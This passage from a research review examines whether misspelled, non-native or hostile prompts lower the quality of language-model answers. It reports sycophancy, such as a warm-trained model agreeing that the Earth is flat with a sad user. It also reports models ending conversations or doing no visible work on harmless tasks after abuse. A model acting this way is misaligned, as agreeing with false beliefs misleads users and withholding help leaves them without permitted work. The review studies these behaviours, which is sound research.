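Preference training caused surprisingly little of the increase. Across three models and three benchmarks, it raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Much of the rise in social sycophancy, such as validating users' feelings and avoiding direct advice, had happened by the end of instruction tuning. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger chatbots wrote much of the instruction data. Those chatbots had gone through preference training themselves, so the data could have passed on raters'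 preferences.

Yang and colleagues' result for OLMo 3 seems to conflict with the one from Blank and colleagues. They found that the preference stage increased how often the model abandoned correct answers by only 3.3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%. But they used mathematical and medical questions and pushback that escalated to citing sources, so the model was already giving way most of the time before that stage. Blank and colleagues used general knowledge questions and shorter challenges, which left much more room for an increase. Both studies found that preference training made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to give way.

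Yao and colleagues resolve more of the dispute by separating two behaviours. They ran 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model shifted towards B. Each base model shifted further when the opinion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of this shift may not be deference, since the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's opinion.

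When the user instead replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every tuned model gave them up more often than its base version did. These results suggest that models start leaning towards claims in the prompt during pretraining, but learn to back down in conversation mainly during tuning.

Counting changed answers can miss such effects. The claim changes an answer only if it shifts the log-probabilities by more than the gap between the model's own answer and the suggested one. Tuning made the typical gap between two and twenty times as large, so a tuned model can change fewer answers even when the claim causes the same shift. Misspellings could likewise shift a tuned model towards a worse answer without lowering its accuracy.

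Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, report a sharper contrast between base and tuned models. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including suggested answers and incorrect worked examples. In four of five model families, the base model switched from a correct answer to the cued one between 0.2% and 4% as often as the tuned model. These percentages compare raw counts, so they may exaggerate the contrast if the base model had fewer correct answers to begin with.

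The exception was Qwen2.5, whose base version gave in more often than its tuned version. Gupta and colleagues note that its developers used tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it, though they couldn't test whether this was the cause. A base model trained on such data learns to predict chatbot writing before it is tuned. Comparisons between a recent base model and its tuned version therefore need to consider how much assistant writing the base model has seen.

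Evidence from inside the model also suggests that sycophancy begins to develop early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that a direction in OLMo 3's activations corresponding to sycophancy forms within the first 0.22% of pretraining and can still steer the finished assistant. This doesn't show that the early model is sycophantic, since a model has to represent flattery to predict dialogue in novels.

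### Training for warmth

All of these studies involve users who express an opinion or an objection. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) also tested prompts in which the user expresses neither. The Oxford researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses to sound warmer while keeping their content and accuracy, then trained five models on the rewritten responses. They asked the original and warm versions of each model questions about trivia, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

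On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. Anger did not change the gap significantly, and admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.24 points.

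The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length. All but the smallest scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so the training had not broadly damaged their abilities. Three models trained on cold, concise versions of the same conversations did about as well as the originals or better.

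The 7.43 points matter most for the misspelled ibuprofen question, because they show that a pleasing manner can make answers worse even when there is nothing to agree with. But the study trained the models on examples to imitate, as in instruction tuning, with no raters or reward. One explanation Ibrahim and colleagues offer is that warmth and honesty are often in tension in human conversation, so a model that learns a warm manner also learns the evasions that go with it. That is close to quality matching, since the model learns a level of accuracy along with a style. The result for anger shows only that anger did not hurt the warm models more than the originals, though it may have hurt both.

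### When would sycophancy spoil a neutral answer?

Sycophancy predicts that a model will agree with a user's mistaken claim, but it is much less clear that it predicts bad work in general. Shapira and colleagues define it as agreement with a false belief that the prompt conveys, and they exclude errors that occur without one. The misspelled ibuprofen question states no belief, so the thin reply is a poor answer but not sycophancy by their definition.

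Sycophancy can explain the poor answer only if misspelling is connected to reward. Raters may create that connection by accepting weaker answers when the user seems less able to check them. Suppose a model gives thorough answers half the time before preference training, and raters prefer a thorough answer to a thin one 80% of the time when the question is tidy but only 60% of the time when it is misspelled. With β = 1 in the formula above, the trained model gives thorough answers to 80% of tidy questions and 60% of misspelled ones. Both kinds of question get thorough answers more often than before, but the rate is now 20 percentage points lower for misspelled questions.

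The gap is about 25 points with β at 2, but it almost disappears with β at 10, because nearly all the answers to both kinds of question are then thorough. Leniency alone therefore produces a gap only when optimisation is fairly weak. For the gap to persist under strong optimisation, raters would have to prefer the thin answer when the question is misspelled, which is a much stronger assumption.

Raters might reward worse answers if they are also the users. People who vote on answers to their own questions, as on Chatbot Arena, may not know enough to notice what is missing, and a short, confident reply is pleasant to read. Sharma and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. Crowd-workers without internet access preferred true explanations to persuasive falsehoods overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This shows that raters reward worse answers more often when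 they can't check them. It isn't evidence about spelling, though, and a person who spells badly may know plenty about medicine.

Tone is another possible explanation. A model might answer a clumsy message more warmly or reassuringly, and the Oxford result suggests that warmth can reduce accuracy. This would be fairly easy to check, because if it is right, replies to misspelled questions should be warmer as well as worse.

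Models do respond to information about the user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised wrongful agreement by about 7 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. But all of the test messages contained a claim, so the study measured how readily the models agreed, not how well they answered neutral questions. Perez and colleagues also tested users described as uneducated, but such a description is a more explicit signal than a typo.

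The argument is different for insults. If the user calls the chatbot useless after it has answered correctly, the insult is a form of pushback, and tuned models often back down when users push back. If the insult comes at the start of a conversation, the model has no answer to abandon, so the only argument left is the earlier suggestion that irritated users want shorter replies.

### The predictions side by side

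The table sets out what sycophancy predicts with and without the premise that raters reward weaker answers to careless questions, alongside quality matching.

| Test | Sycophancy alone | Sycophancy with the premise | Quality matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question, harmless misspellings | No loss | Worse answer | Worse answer |
| Tidy question, false belief | Agreement with the belief | Agreement with the belief | More errors generally, if the belief suggests ignorance |
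| Content of the errors | The user's own claim | Whatever satisfies an undemanding rater | Mistakes typical of careless writers |
| Misspelled question, base model | No loss | Little or no loss | Loss already present |
| Misspelled question, after preference training | No loss | Loss appears or grows | Loss persists or shrinks |
| Misspelled question, user says an expert will check the answer | No loss | Loss may shrink | Little change |
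| Mistake in the assistant's own earlier reply | No loss unless the user endorses it | No loss unless the user endorses it | Large loss |

Some behaviour fits more than one explanation. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to analyse famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the wrong name, although they could identify the right poet when asked. They might have been deferring to the user, or continuing a text that already contained a mistake. A better test would check whether the comments on metre or imagery also get worse, since quality matching would explain that and sycophancy would not.

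The prediction about an expert checker is weak, because the model may have learned only that answers to carelessly spelled prompts are rated leniently. If it never learned why, mentioning that a pharmacist will check the answer won't help.

The rows about training stages best distinguish the explanations, but testing them requires checkpoints from before and after preference training. A loss that first appears at instruction tuning could come from fragility or from sycophancy copied from the chatbots that wrote the instruction data.

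## Measuring whether sloppy writing lowers the quality of answers

Before testing any of these predictions, a researcher needs to show that sloppy writing lowers the quality of answers. This takes some care, because sloppy prompts usually differ from tidy ones in other ways too. People who write in a hurry also leave out details and ask different questions.

### Changing only the writing

The usual solution is to write one question in several ways, each with only one kind of flaw, and compare the answers. If the ibuprofen question has misspellings, no punctuation and muddled word order, and the reply leaves out the risk to the kidneys, nobody can tell which flaw was responsible. The versions should also keep a neutral tone and say nothing about who is writing, since tone and details about the writer can each change the reply on their own.

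*Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs*, an anonymous 2026 draft, separates the flaws unusually well. It is on the website of Bradly Stadie of Northwestern University. His publication list includes *Locating LLM Writing-Style Bias*, by Stadie and Youngmin Ko, which is probably a later version.

The researchers started with ten requests for advice about graduate schools, each from an applicant with fixed grades and experience. They put typos in 0%, 5%, 12% or 20% of the eligible words. Independently, they added zero, two to three, or five to seven confused words (such as "except" for "accept"). They also wrote each request at four levels of complexity, from very simple to highly formal, which made 48 versions of each request. They framed each version in three ways and tried to collect three replies to each prompt from each of four inexpensive chat models, for a total of 17,280 attempted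 responses.

The program that added the typos did not change numbers, so a grade average of 3.7 could not become 7.3. One model rewrote the requests at the different levels of complexity, and a model from another company checked that each rewrite kept the same facts and question.

Even so, the versions differed in length, which affected one result. The most formal requests averaged 162 words, while the others averaged about 115 to 118. Before the researchers adjusted for prompt length, each step towards formality seemed to add 0.27 to the number of schools the models recommended. After the adjustment, each step removed 0.44. The results for typos barely changed, because typos don't affect the number of words.

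Researchers should also send the clean version several times, to see how large a difference can arise by chance.

### Hiding the prompt from the judge

A judge who sees the misspelled question may score the answer more harshly or leniently because of it. That would build into the measurement the same bias that human raters are suspected of.

*Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs* used a model as the judge, rating how encouraging, respectful and specific each reply was from one to five. The judge was shown only the reply, which is enough to rate tone but not to check whether the reply answers the question. It would rate the two lines about ibuprofen as vague without having read that the person also takes blood pressure tablets.

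Zhou and colleagues instead showed their judge a clean translation of the request in place of the version the model received, so the judge could check the answer against what the person meant. But this scoring still penalizes an answer for information missing from the sloppy version, as when a model recommends rice because that version asked for "a food".

Exam questions with fixed answers can be scored without a judge, but they can't show whether a reply left out a warning, which was the problem with the ibuprofen answers.

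Blinding can also fail if the reply mentions the errors in the prompt. A judge who reads "I assume you mean ibuprofen" can tell that the prompt contained an error, so researchers should remove such remarks before scoring.

Model judges also need to be checked against people. Two people rated 100 of the replies that Zhou and colleagues collected. The raters' agreement with each other was 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the two raters' average. With only 100 replies, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 0.7.

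Random errors by the judge matter little because they average out over 170,000 replies. A consistent bias would matter more. If the judge rates rich vocabulary higher, and models use richer vocabulary when the prompt does, part of the measured drop in quality would come from the judge's bias. To rule this out, people would have to rate replies to both fluent and clumsy prompts without knowing which were which, and the researchers would have to check whether the judge's ratings differ from the human ratings in the same direction for both. The draft on graduate schools reports no human check of its judge, although it also counts words and schools, which requires no judgment.

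### How much fluency matters

Zhou and colleagues used a scheme that teachers apply to essays by learners of English. It gives separate marks from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (mostly grammar) and mechanics. They had a model translate each Chinese request into English at chosen marks for each aspect, then estimated how much each aspect contributed to the quality of the replies.

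Each extra point for one aspect of the prompt was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in reply quality on a five-point scale, depending on the aspect. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. By these estimates, going from the lowest to the highest mark on the most influential aspect goes with about the same gain as making the model a hundred times larger.

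The true effect could be larger, because the estimates hold reply length constant. If clumsy prompts lead to shorter replies that are worse because they leave things out, the estimates exclude that part of the loss.

It could also be smaller, because "content" isn't purely a matter of style. The translating model was told to include "specific, relevant details" at the highest level, and vague, off-topic or insufficient ideas at the lowest. If it followed the lowest-level instructions, the answering model would get less useful information, so a worse reply would be unsurprising.

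Across the 100 translations that people rated, the content level was almost unrelated to how well the meaning survived (a correlation of −0.11), which is somewhat reassuring. But the main analysis seems to use marks that a judge gave to the finished prompts. If so, a request that was vague in the original Chinese would get a low content mark and a weaker answer because of its vagueness, however well someone translated it.

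Zhou and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing pairs of real requests with similar meanings, translated at different levels of fluency. Requests with better content, vocabulary or mechanics still got better replies. Organisation made almost no difference, and requests with better grammar got slightly worse replies. The analysis used only three models, but its result for mechanics is the most relevant to the ibuprofen question because spelling and punctuation can vary without changing the request.

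The finding that replies resemble their prompts in vocabulary and organisation also rests on only those three models, not all 34. The same was true of content, but prompts with better grammar and mechanics got replies with slightly lower marks. The five aspects tend to rise and fall together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The researchers left organisation out of their main analysis for this reason but kept it in this one, so the unexpected negative results may be an artefact of the method.

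The evidence that models don't copy errors in spelling and grammar is firmer, because it comes from all 34 models.

### Typos in requests for advice

In *Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs*, typos changed the length and tone of the advice more than its content. With typos in 20% of the eligible words, the replies were about 27 words shorter than with none. They were also slightly warmer, and the judge rated them 0.08 points higher out of five for encouragement. The number of schools, their average ranking and the judge's rating for specificity did not change detectably. Confused words had much the same effect, though they shortened the replies by only about 13 words.

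The warmer replies were not worse by any measure in the draft, which counts against the idea that sycophancy makes answers worse through a warmer tone. But the measures were fairly narrow. Nobody checked what the missing 27 words were, and they could have included a warning about the kidneys.

Formal wording had a larger effect on the substance of the advice. Replies to the most formal requests were 24 words longer than replies to the simplest ones but named 1.3 fewer schools. The judge also rated these replies 0.43 points lower for specificity.

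The researchers made the same changes to questions from three standard tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several passages). Going from the simplest to the most formal wording changed accuracy by no more than about three percentage points. Typos had even less effect, as increasing them from zero to 20% lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points on GSM8K and caused no statistically detectable loss on the other two tests.

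Many of these typos were easy to decipher. For example, one science question contained the phrase "mostt likelg result of this faster spiin". The researchers also kept only the questions that they could rewrite at all four levels without changing the meaning, which were between 13% and 18% of those they tried. Questions that keep their meaning when rewritten this way may also be unusually robust to typos.

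### Larger losses on exam questions

*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger drops. The researchers used one tool to rewrite questions as beginners in English might write them, with patterns typical of speakers of eight languages. They used another to add typos at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, for four tuned models. The range in the last column covers the eight first languages.

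| Model | Clean | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos | Beginner's English, no typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 68.8–73.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 77.3 | 65.8–69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 68.6 | 65.6 | 62.6 | 55.3–58.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 58.7 | 54.0 | 50.1 | 47.6–50.2 |

Beginner's English with no added typos lowered the quality of GPT-5.2's answers at least twice as much as the heaviest typos did. Quality matching could explain this if clumsy grammar suggests a less knowledgeable writer. But exam questions in law or medicine depend on exact terms that a beginner wouldn't know, so the rewriting may have removed information the model needed. Liu and colleagues relied on the rewriting tool to preserve the meaning and report no separate check that it did.

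Liu and colleagues also tested conversations, using GPT-4o to score the answers. When prompts combined beginner's English with heavy typos, scores for helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity each fell by 0.75 to 0.77 points. They suggest that the drops were so similar because the models had trouble understanding the prompts. But the scores might also fall together if the models were imitating a less competent writer, or if GPT-4o based all four scores on one overall judgment of each answer.

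### Why the losses differ

The studies' results on typos are more alike than their headline figures suggest. GPT-5.2 lost 0.8 points on MMLU at a typo rate of 10% and 1.8 points at 40%. The draft on graduate schools tested rates only up to 20% and found losses of less than a point. The two studies count typos slightly differently, but their results are close where their rates overlap. The large losses occurred mostly at a rate of 70%, and very few people misspell that many of their words.

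Model size also matters. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) tested each model only on questions it could answer correctly when they were clean, so every model started at 100%. As the researchers added typos to as many as 16 tokens, larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. Older models may have been more sensitive to errors. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites tests from 2023 in which small errors cut performance by roughly 20% to 33%.

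Typos may lower accuracy partly because they can split familiar words into tokens that the model rarely sees together. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, isolated this effect by giving models correctly spelled mathematics problems with every character as a separate token. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B, but from 82.8% to 69.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. The text contained no errors, so the models had no careless writing to match. Small models may lose accuracy on real typos in the same way.

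But model size can't explain everything. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B are nearly the same size and had the same score on clean text, but at the highest typo rate Qwen lost 6.6 points and Llama lost 19.1. More than half of Llama's loss appeared at the lowest typo rate. Those same mild typos lowered its score by only about one point when the question was already in beginner's English. Liu and colleagues interpret this as saturation, meaning that once one problem with the text has hurt a model's performance, adding another hurts it less. The measurement would still be worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

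Typos lower scores more on some tasks than on others. At a typo rate of 70%, GPT-5.2's score fell from 78.4% to 52.9% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions. On AlpacaFarm, where a judge compares the model's answer with a reference answer, it fell only from 92.2% to 91.4%. If an instruction asks for exactly four paragraphs, a typo in "four" can ruin the answer. In a request for advice about graduate schools that is more than a hundred words long, the model can usually work out a damaged word from the rest.

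### Testing for lost information

This difference between tasks suggests that some of the loss occurs because models misread the question. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) supports this by comparing types of error. The researchers tested five models on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which the model must identify who a pronoun refers to. At an error rate of 30%, scores on sentences that fit gender stereotypes fell by 4.1 points with wrong prepositions, 3.5 with wrong verb forms, 2.4 with misspellings, and 1.8 with errors in words such as "a" and "the". Prepositions often show how the people in a sentence are related, so it makes sense that errors in them lower scores the most.

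On sentences that went against a stereotype, the losses were two to three times as large for most types of error, reaching 12.4 points for prepositions. The models seem to have relied on the stereotype when the sentence became harder to read. This complicates one of the tests for quality matching, because a model that answers a misspelled question with a popular myth may be imitating a careless writer, or it may have misread the question and given the most familiar answer.

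One way to check whether errors removed information from a prompt is to correct the sloppy version and run it again. The person or program correcting it must not see the clean original prompt, or they could restore information that the errors had removed. If the corrected prompt gets as good an answer as the original, the sloppy version must have contained everything needed.

*Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) tested GPT-5.4 on original text in Hausa, a West African language, on the same text with added errors, and on a version corrected by a program. On a general exam, the score fell from 79 to 74 with errors and rose to 76 after correction. On school mathematics, it fell from 58 to 49 and stayed there after correction. The incomplete recovery is hard to interpret, because either the errors destroyed information or the program was bad at restoring it. Having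 a person check a sample of the corrections against the originals could show which. Small differences should also be treated with caution, because the model scored higher on the corrected law questions (82) than on the originals (79).

Even if correcting a sloppy prompt fully restored the quality of the answers, the reason could be that the question became easier to read or that the signs of a careless writer were gone. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking the model to restate the question before answering.

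Zhuo and colleagues tested a much harsher kind of noise, inserting an invisible character after every character of GSM8K problems. With its step-by-step thinking mode off, Qwen3-30B solved 94.1% of the clean problems but only 43.4% of the noisy ones. Telling the model to clean up the text first raised its accuracy on the noisy problems to 66.0%, and adding a worked example raised it to 78.8%. Without this help, the model therefore got many of the noisy problems wrong because it failed to read them.

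The individual replies are more informative than the totals. When the model restated a problem correctly without being told to, it solved the problem 93% of the time. When its restatement contained a mistake or left something out, it was right only 28% of the time. When the researchers told it to restate every problem, correct restatements rose from 22% to 82% of replies, but the model solved only 76% of the problems it had restated correctly.

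Lost information can't easily explain why a model fails after writing out the correct question. The remaining gap could come from quality matching, or from the model being distracted by the noise still in its prompt. The problems the model restated only when told to may also have been harder. And the researchers used the same model to help sort the restatements, so some of the "correct" ones may have contained mistakes.

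Restating has another drawback as a test. It adds a tidy version of the question, in the assistant's own words, to the conversation, which raises the quality of the context. Better answers after restating would therefore be consistent with both quality matching and lost information. Asking for the restatement in a separate conversation is safer. Researchers can then identify which questions the model understands and check whether it answers those questions worse in the original conversation.

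*Latent Undertow* (2026) uses a related approach. A judge examined 594 pairs of replies, one to a clean prompt and one to the same prompt with small typos. The judge rated separately whether the typos left the intent intact and whether the replies were equivalent. If the intent is intact but the reply is worse, lost information is probably not the cause. Some small typos do damage the intent, though. One prompt asked for the capital of "Crance", and a reader without the original can't be certain that this means France.

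A more direct test would use several versions of one question. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Version of the prompt | Lost information | Quality matching |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled question | Worse answer | Worse answer |
| Misspelled question, corrected without sight of the original | Still worse if the text no longer contains the information | As good as the clean version |
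| Misspelled question, then a correct restatement by the user | As good as the clean version | Somewhat worse |
| Clean question after a misspelled paragraph about something else | As good as the clean version | Worse answer |

The last two versions are the most useful because they include the clean question, so the only difference left is the signs of carelessness. If a model answers them worse, lost information can't be the reason. That still wouldn't prove quality matching, because a fragile model might also do badly on them.

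Zhuo and colleagues came close to running the last version. They put background with no useful information in front of the mathematics problems and added noise to both. With the longest background, accuracy fell from 43.4% to 5.2%, although the same background without noise lowered it by less than a percentage point. But because the problems were noisy too, the model may have had more trouble finding them in a longer noisy text. Adding noise only to the background would have settled whether this caused the drop.

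### What fits quality matching, and what doesn't

Several results are consistent with quality matching. Zhou and colleagues found that models gave worse replies to prompts with poor mechanics, even when the requests had similar meanings. Replies also resembled their prompts in vocabulary and organisation. On GSM8K, typos lowered accuracy slightly even though they left the numbers intact.

The evidence doesn't fit the simplest version of quality matching, in which worse writing makes the answer worse in every respect. Models answered misspelled prompts with correct spelling, and typos in a fifth of the eligible words left the number and ranking of the recommended schools unchanged. Formal wording made the advice vaguer, although it should have signalled a competent writer. On the science and mathematics tests, most models did best with moderately simple or moderately formal questions, and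 worse at one or both extremes.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) found that a prompt's style only weakly predicts the reply's style. The researchers had models write emails, job applications and resignation letters from prompts that differed in language features associated with gender, such as hedges. The prompt's complexity explained at most 34% of the variation in the reply's complexity, and for measures of style the figure was at most 8%. A model that closely imitated its prompt would presumably copy these features, though they aren't the same as quality.

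A weaker version of quality matching remains possible. All the models in the three main studies had been tuned, which could hide the effect of the first few errors. GPT-5.2's results on MMLU roughly fit this, since its score fell by one point when the typo rate rose from 10% to 40%, and by another three when the rate rose from 40% to 70%. Lost information would produce a similar curve, because a reader can guess one damaged word from its neighbours, but not when most of the neighbours are damaged too.

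## Measuring whether hostile wording lowers the quality of answers

Researchers still disagree about whether hostile wording makes answers worse or better, even though hostility should be easier to study than typos, because an insult can leave the question readable.

### What each explanation predicts

If models match the quality of the text, they should give hostile messages the kind of reply such messages usually get, and they should be less accurate when an insult casts doubt on the assistant's competence. "Do you even know how to solve this?" should therefore lower accuracy more than a threat to shut the model down, which implies nothing about its competence.

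If a model is sycophantic, we would expect it to appease a hostile user, for example by apologizing, flattering them or abandoning a correct answer. In most exam-style tests, though, the insult comes before the model has answered, and the user hasn't hinted at which answer they want, so sycophancy gives little reason to expect worse answers.

The extra words might also distract the model, in which case praise of the same length should lower answer quality as much as abuse does. Many hostile prompts also contain an instruction, such as "answer right now", that the model may just be obeying. Comparing answers to the same question with and without an insult can't separate these possibilities.

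### Early results in opposite directions

*Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested prompts of varying politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. Impolite prompts often led to worse answers, extreme politeness didn't reliably help, and the best level of politeness depended on the language.

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) lists some of those scores. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B made more mistakes with the rudest of eight prompts, which called the model a scumbag. GPT-4 scored 76.5% with the rudest prompt and 75.8% with the politest. Its lowest and highest scores, 73.9% and 79.1%, came from neighbouring levels of politeness, so the exact wording may have mattered more than the tone.

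In Dobariya and Kumar's own experiment, GPT-4o did better with rude prompts than with polite ones. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions with answers, then put a polite or rude phrase before each question. GPT-4o got 80.8% right with very polite phrases and 84.8% with very rude ones, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

On 50 questions, a gap of four percentage points amounts to two questions. The difference was still highly significant in the paper's t-tests because they compared overall scores from ten runs in each tone, treating repeated runs of the same questions as independent evidence. GPT-4o's scores barely varied between runs, staying between 80% and 82% with very polite phrases. The tests therefore show that the gap would probably reappear on those 50 questions, but not that rudeness would help on others. If rudeness changed exactly two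 answers, both from wrong to right, a sign test that counts each question once would give a p-value of 0.5.

The gap did not reappear even when Dobariya and Kumar repeated the experiment on the same questions in a second paper, *Mind Your Tone* (February 2026). GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite phrases and 82.6% with very rude ones, a difference equal to a fifth of one question.

### Larger tests on exam questions

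Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, put the "poor creature" line before 1,446 exam questions in six subjects. They ran GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout ten times each and averaged the runs for each question before testing for significance, so no question counted more than once. The models scored lower with the rude version than with the neutral or very polite version in 27 of 36 comparisons, and higher in five. Only three of the 36 differences were statistically significant, and chance would produce about two.

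Scores fell most clearly in philosophy, where the rude line lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 3.1 points. The very polite line also lowered it, by 2.1 points, so the drop looks more like distraction than a reaction to hostility. Comparing the two lines directly avoids this problem, since each is eleven words long. In both the science and the humanities averages, which cover three subjects each, all three models scored lower with the rude line than with the polite one, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. This suggests that hostility itself may slightly lower scores, but the comparison used only one rude and one polite wording.

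Dobariya and Kumar's 2026 paper also includes a larger test, with 570 questions from MMLU and two more extreme tones, flattery and threats. GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell from 82.4% with no added phrase to 71.2% with threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." That is about 63 fewer correct answers, far too many to explain by chance.

Two months later, the same researchers got a very different result in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026). They again used 570 MMLU questions, but started every prompt, including the neutral ones, with an opening of 18 to 25 words and told the models to reason step by step. GPT-5-nano now scored 86.4% with the neutral opening and 86.9% with the threat. The table gives the change from neutral in percentage points for both papers.

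| Model | Insult, May | Threat, May | Flattery, May | Insult, July | Threat, July | Flattery, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | −4.4 | −11.1 | −4.3 | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.4 | −2.4 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −3.9 | −6.7 | −10.4 | −2.3 | −1.2 | −1.4 |

The effect of a threat reversed in three of the four models. The wording and the request for reasoning changed together, so either could have caused the reversal.

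Flattery mostly moved the scores in the same direction as insults and threats, possibly because each paper measures all three changes from the same neutral prompt, so anything unusual about that prompt shifts them together. The neutral opening in July had some odd wording, asking for "the single letter" and mentioning the model's "parametric knowledge". Comparing insults directly with flattery avoids relying on the neutral prompt, and neither is consistently worse. Flash Lite did 6.5 points better with insults than with flattery in May, but 0.9 points worse in July.

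These results don't fit a simple version of quality matching, in which hostility lowers accuracy and praise doesn't. They fit distraction somewhat better, although distraction can't easily explain why GPT-4o did slightly better in July with every other tone than with the neutral one.

The rude opening in the July prompts also contradicted the instruction to reason step by step, because it told the model to answer immediately and not to "give any extra text". Flash Lite lost three points with this opening, its largest loss in any tone. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that the model got wrong with the rude opening but right with the neutral one. The net difference was 17 questions, so the model must have got about eight others right with the rude opening but wrong with the neutral one. A split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 200 comparisons, but a chance result is more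 likely here because this was the largest of six differences.

In about 20 of the 25 cases, the model chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. In a physics question about a projectile launched from a moving truck, it applied the standard 45° rule and ignored the truck's speed. Quality matching predicts careless mistakes like this, but the prompt had also told the model to hurry, which could have caused them instead. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test an insult that doesn't ask for speed and a polite request that does.

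### Threats and coding

*Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that threatened the model with "very negative consequences" unless it met the highest possible standard, but did not demand speed. The researchers compared this prompt with a neutral request and six other approaches, including flattery, an appeal to friendship and an offer of credit. Five open-weight models wrote code, which the researchers checked by running tests.

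On LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming puzzles, the threat and a slightly reworded version of it both lowered correctness by a small but statistically significant amount. None of the other approaches did, even though the inspirational one was longer than the threat. This is evidence against the explanation that extra words distract the model. The analysis used one run per prompt and accounted for differences between puzzles, so it didn't count repeated runs as independent evidence.

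The effect did not extend to SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software. Across 485 tasks, the approach made no significant difference to correctness. Real tasks come with much more text, which could weaken the effect of a threat. Scores on this benchmark also varied more between runs, so a small effect would be harder to detect.

Deaconu and colleagues suggest that coercive language may be associated in the training data with faster, less careful responses. This explanation is close to quality matching, but they tested only finished models and didn't examine the training data. The threat also didn't insult the model's competence, so if quality matching caused the loss, the model must have been matching the general quality of replies to threats.

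### Replies that stop doing the work

Correctness scores miss some effects of hostile wording. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) scored 22,500 replies from five models on eight qualities, including clarity, depth, conciseness and toxicity. Polite prompts raised the average score by up to 11%, but the best tone varied by language. Courteous or direct prompts did best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish. None of the eight scores measured correctness, and an accurate but unfriendly reply would lose marks for toxicity.

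Evidence on whether impolite prompts get curt answers is mixed too. Mehta and colleagues cite one study in which ChatGPT gave shorter, less positive answers to impolite prompts, and another in which impolite users got wordy, less efficient replies.

Recent models may stop helping abusive users altogether. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmless coding, writing, planning and factual tasks in English and Chinese. Over five messages, the user went from a neutral request to sustained abuse. In the final reply, Gemini 3.1 Pro unconditionally ended 24 of 48 conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol ended 15. Claude Fable 5 always remained available but did visible work on the task in only 7 of its 48 final replies, compared with 44 for Grok 4.5.

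Appeasement doesn't predict this, since a model trying to please an angry user would be unlikely to end the conversation or object to the user's tone. Quality matching could explain some of the exits, because people leave abusive conversations too. But the replies often combined an objection to the abuse with an offer to help later, which looks more like behavior developers taught the models. The large differences between models also suggest that tuning matters, although Guey and colleagues did not test base models.

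These replies need to be scored separately from wrong answers. A scorer who marks "I can help when you're ready" as wrong will record a large drop in competence when the model has only declined to continue. A test with a single insult would also miss this behaviour almost entirely, because no model ended the conversation unconditionally in the first three replies.

### When sycophancy rises and correctness falls

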